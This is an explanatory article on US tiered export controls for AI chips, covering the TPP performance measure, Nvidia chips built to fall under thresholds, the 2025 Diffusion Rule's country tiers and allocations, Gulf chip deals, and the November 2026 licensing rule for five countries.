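# Tiered export controls on AI chips and the alternatives that excluded countries turn to

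## AI chips, export licences and how a chip's power is counted

Tiered export controls on AI chips are US rules that give buyers different levels of access to the processors used to train and run advanced AI models. Access depends on the chip's power, the destination country, and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these rules in October 2022, targeting China, and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 it published the Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers, but the government never enforced it. The present rules date from 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and put new limits on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data center over a network.

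The official reasons for the controls have stayed much the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that banning sales only to the Chinese military would not be enough, because China deliberately merges its civilian and military sectors and exporters have trouble telling which customers are purely civilian.

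In its newest documents, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The change follows Executive Order 14434, according to a footnote in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the same wording. "SI chips" are the same chips as "AI chips", under the same legal classification.

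### What the chips do, and why buyers want thousands of them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images on screens. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a separate small calculation. A GPU has thousands of simple units that do these calculations at the same time, far more than an ordinary processor can do at once. Since 2017, Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, has also built in special units for multiplying these tables. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, using 64 "multiply-accumulate" operations (A × B + C) in one tick of the chip's clock. The legal measure of a chip's power counts these operations.

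To train a model, a developer runs data through the network in batches and slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each one. Training a leading model in 2023 could take 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years. Ten thousand chips would need about a month, but only if they spent little of that time idle. Each chip holds part of the model or the data and has to exchange results with other chips at every step, so chips sit idle when the links between them are slow.

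Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needs of large models double every 6 to 10 months, but they find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled about every 17 months. Developers cover most of the difference by buying more chips. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer, but a service with millions of users still needs the same kind of clusters.

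A government can control the supply of AI chips because so few firms provide them. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's two American rivals, AMD and Intel, have narrowed its lead in hardware without threatening its position, partly because most AI software relies on Nvidia's own programming tools. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan, one of a handful of companies able to manufacture them. TSMC's factories depend on American machinery and design software. In a 2023 document, BIS called the items it controlled "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not make, but it conceded that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening.

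### How a licence works

An exporter first classifies the product under the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a code. Powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The code, destination, customer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other government departments. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile in August 2026, the application must state the combined computing power of everything in the shipment.

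The outcome then depends largely on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a problem. Under case-by-case review, they start with no leaning either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. This is not a legal ban, but sellers can't count on getting a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for China in October 2022 and kept it in 2023. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy in January 2026, a month after the government agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers.

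The most important list of destinations here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. Together these places form the excluded tier. In 2023 BIS also began to require licences for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (concerns about the spread of missile technology), such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It exempted countries that are also on its lists of close partners. For the rest of D:1 and D:4 it promised a presumption of approval, because it worried that chips would be passed on to China, not that these countries would misuse them.

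That promise had an important exception. BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, so it introduced a headquarters test. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, including to allied countries, if it knows that the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A data center in Frankfurt that belongs to a Chinese cloud company therefore counts as a Chinese customer. The test applies only to companies that receive chips, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents time on someone else's. BIS presents its November 2026 rule on remote access as a "logical extension" of the test to that case.

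The chips are made in Taiwan, so these controls would achieve little if US law covered only goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools, the chip falls under US rules and the factory needs a licence from BIS to deliver it, even though no American firm takes part in the deal. In October 2022, BIS created two such rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List. Since 2023, the chip rule has applied worldwide when the customer fails the headquarters test. The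 November 2026 changes kept that worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know how powerful they are. In 2023 BIS gave factories a warning sign: more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. In 2025 BIS began requiring factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with a specification from a BIS-approved designer or a transistor count below 30 billion (the H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule gives designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

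### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The legal text, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

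summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects an industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet.

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying the operations per second by the bit length cancels out that difference, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a more convenient precision. If the results still differ across precisions, the highest one counts.

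The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it does about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same result. The main legal threshold is 4,800, so the H100 is at more than three times the limit. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which makes its TPP about 4,990, only 4% over the threshold. The H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion at 16 bits and has a TPP of about 2,370, roughly half the threshold.

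Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume "sparsity", a technique in which half the numbers in a table are zeros and the chip skips them. This doubles the advertised speed, but TPP leaves sparsity out, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. Putting the doubled speed into the formula gives the H100 a TPP of nearly 32,000, instead of the correct 15,800. Their results also offer a rough check on the figures above. They calculate that the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip in their data, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. The H100 should therefore have about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which matches the figures of 15,800 and 2,370.

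TPP can be added up across chips, so BIS can set limits for whole data centers. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a total of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s. Analysts often compare stocks of different chips this way, in H100-equivalents.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out the data-rate limit. The rule presumably combined the two conditions because large training runs need fast chips with fast links. But a chip below either threshold did not need a licence, so Nvidia could design one for China by reducing only its processing power or only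 its data rate.

Nvidia chose to slow the links between chips, cutting their speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second on the A800, a version of the A100, and from 900 to 400 on the H800, a version of the H100. The H800 also had slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Both chips kept their full speed at the precisions that AI developers use. Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss in software, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek later did on the H800. A year after the first rule, BIS acknowledged that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

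The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed condition, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences on processing power alone. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800 per chip, a designer could cut one large chip into several small ones and sell the buyer more of them. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19, which stays the same when the chip is cut up. The 2023 rule covers any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips.

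BIS also created a lower level of control for weaker data-center chips. It covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92. Sellers could ship these to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first. Gaming chips and other products not meant for data centers stayed outside both levels unless their TPP reached 4,800.

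Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits. Its TPP of 2,370 is just under 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 is just under 3.2, so it escaped even the lower level of control. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced in the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | First of the two rules to restrict it |
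|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | neither |

The larger omission, shown in the memory column, is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Neither TPP nor performance density includes it. This is often tolerable for training, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. But in inference, a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's parameters again for each piece. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 48 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 48 pieces of text per second, although the chip's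 arithmetic units could in principle handle about 14,000. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but would serve the same user faster, at up to 57 pieces per second. Operators use more of the arithmetic units by answering many users with each pass through the parameters, which restores some of the H100's advantage.

In 2024 BIS imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that these do not cover memory already packaged with a processor. The H20's memory was therefore no obstacle to selling it. How far the H20 lags behind the best American hardware depends heavily on the measure: the B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only about twice its memory bandwidth.

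## The three country tiers of the January 2025 rule

Before 2025, buyers in most countries could order any number of AI chips without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for exports to countries in the excluded tier, to those countries' companies abroad, and to some other countries such as Saudi Arabia. The Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the most powerful class of data-center chips anywhere in the world, but lifted or eased that requirement for most buyers. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

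### Who was in which tier

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria: a country's government had to have measures against diversion (the movement of chips to prohibited buyers), and its firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its partners. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) suspects that the United States also wanted partners whose export enforcement closely matched its own. The top tier excluded Poland and the Baltic states, despite their strong support for US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

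Companies in the top tier could buy chips without a licence or a limit once they had signed a certificate. It committed them not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the top tier unless BIS agreed, and not to rent such customers enough computing power to train the very large models that the rule covered. If a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

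BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for the excluded tier. The middle tier contained all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in this tier along with Yemen.

A company could buy on the terms given to allies only if both it and its ultimate parent were based in top-tier countries. A German company's data center in Frankfurt qualified, but an Indian company's data center there would have needed a licence or another form of approval for anything beyond a small order. If the owner was Chinese, BIS would presumptively refuse a licence, as it had since 2023.

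### How a middle-tier country could get chips

The simplest way to get chips was to order a small number, because each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to purchases from all sellers combined, and sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. They also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The White House claimed in its fact sheet on the rule that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

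A larger order needed a licence and used up part of a national allocation. Each country, whether India or Iceland, was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, which Harithas estimated would cost roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval until a country had used its allocation and would then follow a "policy of denial", which sounds stricter than a presumption of denial. Applicants had to show a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, so a company could not easily reserve part of the allocation for a later project.

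A government could double its country's allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s by Perkins Coie's calculation, if it gave the United States security assurances. The White House wanted these agreements to align the other country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the legal list from July 2025, shows no country with a larger allocation.

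Data center companies could avoid the national allocation by becoming "validated end users", buyers that US officials had vetted in advance. BIS created this status for data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into national and universal versions.

Companies from any country outside the excluded tier could apply for the national version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave each approved company a separate allowance in each country where it held this status. The allowance started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 1.58 billion (100,000) by the end of that year, 4.27 billion (270,000) by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), none of this counted against the national allocation. Several approved companies could operate in the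 same country, so the figure of 50,000 chips per country, which much of the debate focused on, did not limit how many chips a country could host.

In return, companies accepted a lot of US oversight. They had to protect their chips and data to FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, meet rules on ownership, staff and suppliers, and disclose business with governments and militaries in the excluded tier. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, they also had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also lists a credible plan to respect human rights, or a record of doing so, as a requirement.

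Only companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for the universal version. One approval let them build data centers in any country outside the excluded tier, provided they gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. But they could have no more than 25% of their computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

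An American cloud company with one million H100-equivalents must keep at least 500,000 at home. It may put at most 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four countries to use the full amount. It can put the remaining 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan, or keep them at home. Because the limits are shares of the company's total, a company that has reached the limit in one country can expand there only if it also expands elsewhere. To go from 70,000 to 80,000 in Malaysia, it would need a total of about 1.14 million, so it would have to install about 133,000 more outside Malaysia.

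These percentages applied only to companies with universal status. An American company without it could still apply for ordinary licences, but its chips would count against the host country's allocation.

| Way into the middle tier | Limit | In H100s | Uses the national allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
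| Licence, after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 5.06 billion TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total per country, 25% outside the top tier | 70,000 per country for a company with one million | No |

### What happens to a fixed cap as chips improve

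BIS set the caps in TPP, so a more powerful chip uses up more of the allocation. Using figures from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Harithas calculates that the national allocation would cover 50,000 H100s, 21,987 of the newer B200s, or 13,192 GB300s. If performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the allocation would cover about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. The annual limit on small orders would fall from 1,700 H100s to about 450 GB300s, and then to about 220 of the 2027 chips.

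The 13,192 GB300s can do as much arithmetic as the 50,000 H100s, so the country does not lose computing power. But leading developers keep building larger clusters, and a country with a fixed allocation falls further behind them each year. Harithas's description of the cap as shrinking is therefore only partly right.

BIS allowed for this growth only when setting the allowance for validated companies, which rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 while the national allocation stayed the same. This was at least partly deliberate, since BIS wrote that the national allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for validated status.

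### Controls on closed models

The rule also restricted the export of some trained models. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are computer files. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are not public) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, ten times what a leading model could take in 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, no existing model met the threshold in January 2025 (*With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, 2025).

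Outside the top tier, BIS would presumptively refuse these licenses. It made an exception for companies headquartered in the top tier, which could store such models in middle-tier data centers if they met security conditions. The rule put no new limits on access through apps or programming interfaces, so customers in other countries could keep using the models over the internet.

BIS also claimed authority over foreign models. If a developer in Brazil used controlled chips to train a closed model above the threshold, US export law would cover the weights even if no American took part. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the scope "breathtaking". The law firm doubts that all foreign developers would learn of the claim, or accept it if they did.

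Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none that had passed 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A model made by training an open model further was also exempt if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

A second exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model if they could download a better one for free. The threshold would therefore rise whenever anyone in any country published a strong enough open model. The controls could only protect the lead that closed models had over open ones, which turned out to be short. One week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model. Rhodium Group considers it comparable to o1, a reasoning model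 that OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier.

### Why the Biden administration wanted tiers

Part of the motive was administrative. After BIS extended its licence requirements to the Gulf states in 2023, the Emirati technology company G42 needed months of negotiation to get Nvidia chips. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Biden administration saw the deal as a success but thought that negotiating this way with every country and company would be too slow. It wanted standard terms that would get similar concessions from many buyers at once.

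Heim (2025) explains in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, that the rule also used computing power as leverage over how AI spreads around the world. The United States and its allies supplied the chips and could ask for security measures and political alignment in return. The White House fact sheet described the goal as a world in which AI runs on "American rails". Rhodium Group infers that the government wanted to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative.

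BIS was also trying to keep the largest training runs in the top tier. It set the allowances for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance for the end of 2026 was 270,000 H100s, so BIS apparently expected frontier developers to need clusters of about that size by the end of 2025. It argued that spreading the technology in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights reached more countries.

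Even under the caps, a middle-tier country with no validated companies could have trained a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold for weight controls if it had put its whole national allocation of about 50,000 H100s into a single cluster. Running at 40% of peak speed, the cluster would have needed about two months. A validated company with its full allowance for the end of 2025 could have done so in one month. The caps would mainly have kept these countries from matching the larger training runs that BIS expected at the frontier.

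### The objections

Nvidia and the American cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". The Carnegie Endowment notes that companies had obvious commercial reasons to object, but it also reports industry's strategic argument that countries unhappy with the American conditions would buy from Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese suppliers instead.

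In early 2025, China showed little sign of being able to supply them. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips to meet its own needs. Harithas puts the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. Harithas also cites a forecast that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million processors in the United States alone, and those would be more powerful. The industry's argument is more convincing over a longer period. Both Harithas and the Carnegie Endowment accept that China might eventually make enough good chips to weaken the American position.

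Harithas was more worried that middle-tier countries would try to depend less on either power. They might work together on AI systems that were well behind the frontier but good enough for most purposes. The exemption for open models gave them another reason to do so, since the American controls would not apply to published weights. China already contributed the most open models, so the rule could have strengthened its influence even if China exported no chips. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the caps never took effect, so there is no direct evidence of how countries would have responded.

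The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 16 in the middle. Gibson Dunn lists the remaining member, Cyprus, which is in Country Group D:5, in the excluded tier. Rhodium Group objected that this would fracture the EU's internal market. For example, under the certificate for top-tier buyers, a German company would have needed US approval to move its AI servers to a data center in Poland, or to rent a Polish start-up enough computing power to train a closed model above the threshold. Harithas attributes the omissions from the top tier to American concern that some Eastern European countries might let chips leak to China. But 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier, and that concern could hardly have been equally strong for all of them.

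Rhodium Group's other complaint was that the caps and percentages sometimes ignored market logic and might soon be out of date. The conflict with the market was clearest in Malaysia. Harithas reports that Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's best chips. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that half could support more than a million H100s. The national allocation would have used about 4% of that capacity.

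Malaysian companies could have applied for validated status, but they would have had loans to repay while they waited. Harithas expected many data center owners to rent their buildings to American cloud companies with universal status instead. Those companies also faced limits, and Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken the company over the 7% cap. Still, American companies would have controlled more of Malaysia's computing power, which is roughly what the rule's designers wanted. The designers also had reason to worry about Malaysia in particular, where Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts by 2027.

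The rule would have made buying advanced chips easier for two middle-tier countries, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They had needed a licence for any purchase since 2023, and the rule included an exception for small orders and a presumption of approval. The Carnegie Endowment expected little effect on most other middle-tier countries, because few had the money and ambition to build large AI data centers. More than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the top tier as a whole, according to the SemiAnalysis data that Harithas uses. The percentages for universal status were therefore close to the existing distribution. Harithas replies that countries may resent being forbidden to compete even if they had no realistic chance of winning.

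The rule had supporters among both Democrats and Republicans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, welcomed its approach in the Wall Street Journal. A House committee on China urged the government to go ahead with the rule.

### The decision not to enforce it

In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised to formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, when CustomsMobile's copy included the conditions for both kinds of validated end user.

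This left exporters unsure about an older and more important restriction, the 2023 headquarters test. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into its new worldwide licence requirement. If BIS was ignoring the new requirement, it was unclear whether a seller still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data center in a country such as Malaysia. BIS eventually confirmed that a licence was still needed, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, which covers the same guidance, explains that BIS had dropped the caps for the middle tier but was still enforcing the 2023 test against companies from the excluded tier.

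## Middle-tier countries after the caps were dropped

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it had no replacement ready. Companies in most middle-tier countries could again order unlimited chips, unless their parent company was based in the excluded tier. The Gulf states still needed licences, as they had since 2023. Over the next 18 months, the Trump administration made deals with individual governments, drafted and then withdrew a worldwide system based on the size of each order, and finally required licences for five more countries because it feared chips were reaching China through them.

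### Bargains with the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted to host some of the world's largest data centers and had the money and energy to run them. In May 2025, while President Trump was visiting the region, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country.

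The Commerce Department approved much smaller numbers for local companies. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical account of American policy. It is unclear whether this limit applied to each company or to both together. The figure does not show how many chips were delivered.

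If the chips were GB300s, the most powerful Blackwell model at the time, 35,000 of them would match about 133,000 H100s. An even split would give each country about 66,000, a third more than the Diffusion Rule's basic national allocation through the end of 2027. But a validated company could have installed 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. The deal was therefore generous compared with the old limit on ordinary licences, but fairly normal compared with what G42 might have had as a validated company.

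The terms were different, though. Fudan University reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. G42 had already removed its own Huawei equipment, so the 2025 deal may have added little on that point. The investment promise was new. It averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, and is probably a statement of intent rather than a schedule of payments.

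Few other countries had that much money to bargain with. The United States also still had to negotiate with each government separately, which the Diffusion Rule's standard terms were meant to avoid.

Governments could show their alignment with the United States more easily by joining Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, with the unstated aim of relying less on China. Signing does not entitle them to chips. Seven countries signed at the first summit: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. By the end of July, the initiative included the European Union and about 25 countries, but not Saudi Arabia.

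### The draft based on order size

By March 2026, Commerce Department officials had drafted a much broader rule that would require US permission for almost all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Even British and Japanese buyers, whom the Diffusion Rule had largely exempted, would have needed approval, and the conditions would have depended mainly on how many chips they wanted.

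The details come from Reuters, which had seen a copy of the draft, and from Bloomberg. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) combines the two reports. The table converts the GB300 figures at about 3.8 H100s per chip, the ratio used in the earlier comparison with the national allocations.

| Size of order (GB300s) | In H100s | Main conditions in the draft |
|---|---|---|
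| Up to 1,000 | 3,800 | Lighter review, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | 380,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Approaching 200,000 | 760,000 | Possible site inspections by US officials |
| Over 200,000, for one company in one country | More than 760,000 | Security commitments and investment in American AI infrastructure |

Reports differ on the conditions for the largest orders. According to Reuters, a foreign government might have to invest in American data centers or give security assurances. Bloomberg reported that it would have to do both and that only allies would qualify. The draft did not specify how much investment would count as "matching".

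Small buyers would still have been supervised. An exemption would have required the chipmaker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that stopped them from being linked into large clusters. The software was presumably meant to prevent a company from placing 50 orders of 1,000 chips through different subsidiaries and connecting them all in one building.

The 1,000-chip step was still more than twice as generous as the Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders, which was about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. The top step was also far above the old caps, which even in 2027 would have limited a validated company to 320,000 H100s in one middle-tier country. So the draft was stricter than the Diffusion Rule for allies, but a middle-tier country willing to negotiate could have ended up with more chips.

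Fudan University expected that the middle step would require applicants to disclose what a data center was for, who rented its chips and even the architecture of the models running on them. It thought US officials might also claim a right to inspect servers and operating logs, and argues that data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia would have become a kind of American "enclave". Much of this is predicted from leaked details and existing BIS practice rather than taken from the draft itself, and a Chinese university has reasons to stress the burden of dealing with Washington. The worry about commercial secrets is still reasonable, because a cloud company that reveals its customers' plans to a foreign government may lose those customers.

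Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, raised the opposite objection. He thought the draft could help stop chips from leaking to China, but he called its licence requirements too broad and suspected that the government wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment condition supports that suspicion because, unlike inspections and monitoring software, investing in American data centers does not make chips harder to divert.

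A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views on export controls, and the Commerce Department promised that any new rule would be unlike Biden's, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". On 13 March, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the review of new regulations, listed the draft as withdrawn without giving a reason. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), an administration official described the discussions about the draft as preliminary.

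Three days later another part of the Commerce Department invited companies to join the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales instead of restricting them. Groups of American-led companies could propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. Some groups would keep a complete package ready for any customer, and others would form for a single deal. Fudan University considers this another form of control, since the government chooses the sellers and can influence where computing power goes without reviewing every sale. But companies outside the programme could still sell chips as before, so it is only partly comparable to a licensing system.

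### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a narrower approach on 19 November 2026. Its interim final rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The bureau justified this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

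The same rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of its exceptions and the legal category for the weights of advanced closed models. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains.

As a result, the old middle tier no longer has common rules. Companies in India, Poland and Switzerland do not need a licence merely because of where they are. Companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE need one under the restored 2023 requirement. Companies in Malaysia and Brazil now need one too, because BIS thinks chips sent there may end up in China. The remote-access part of the November rule may also require companies in any of these countries to get a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

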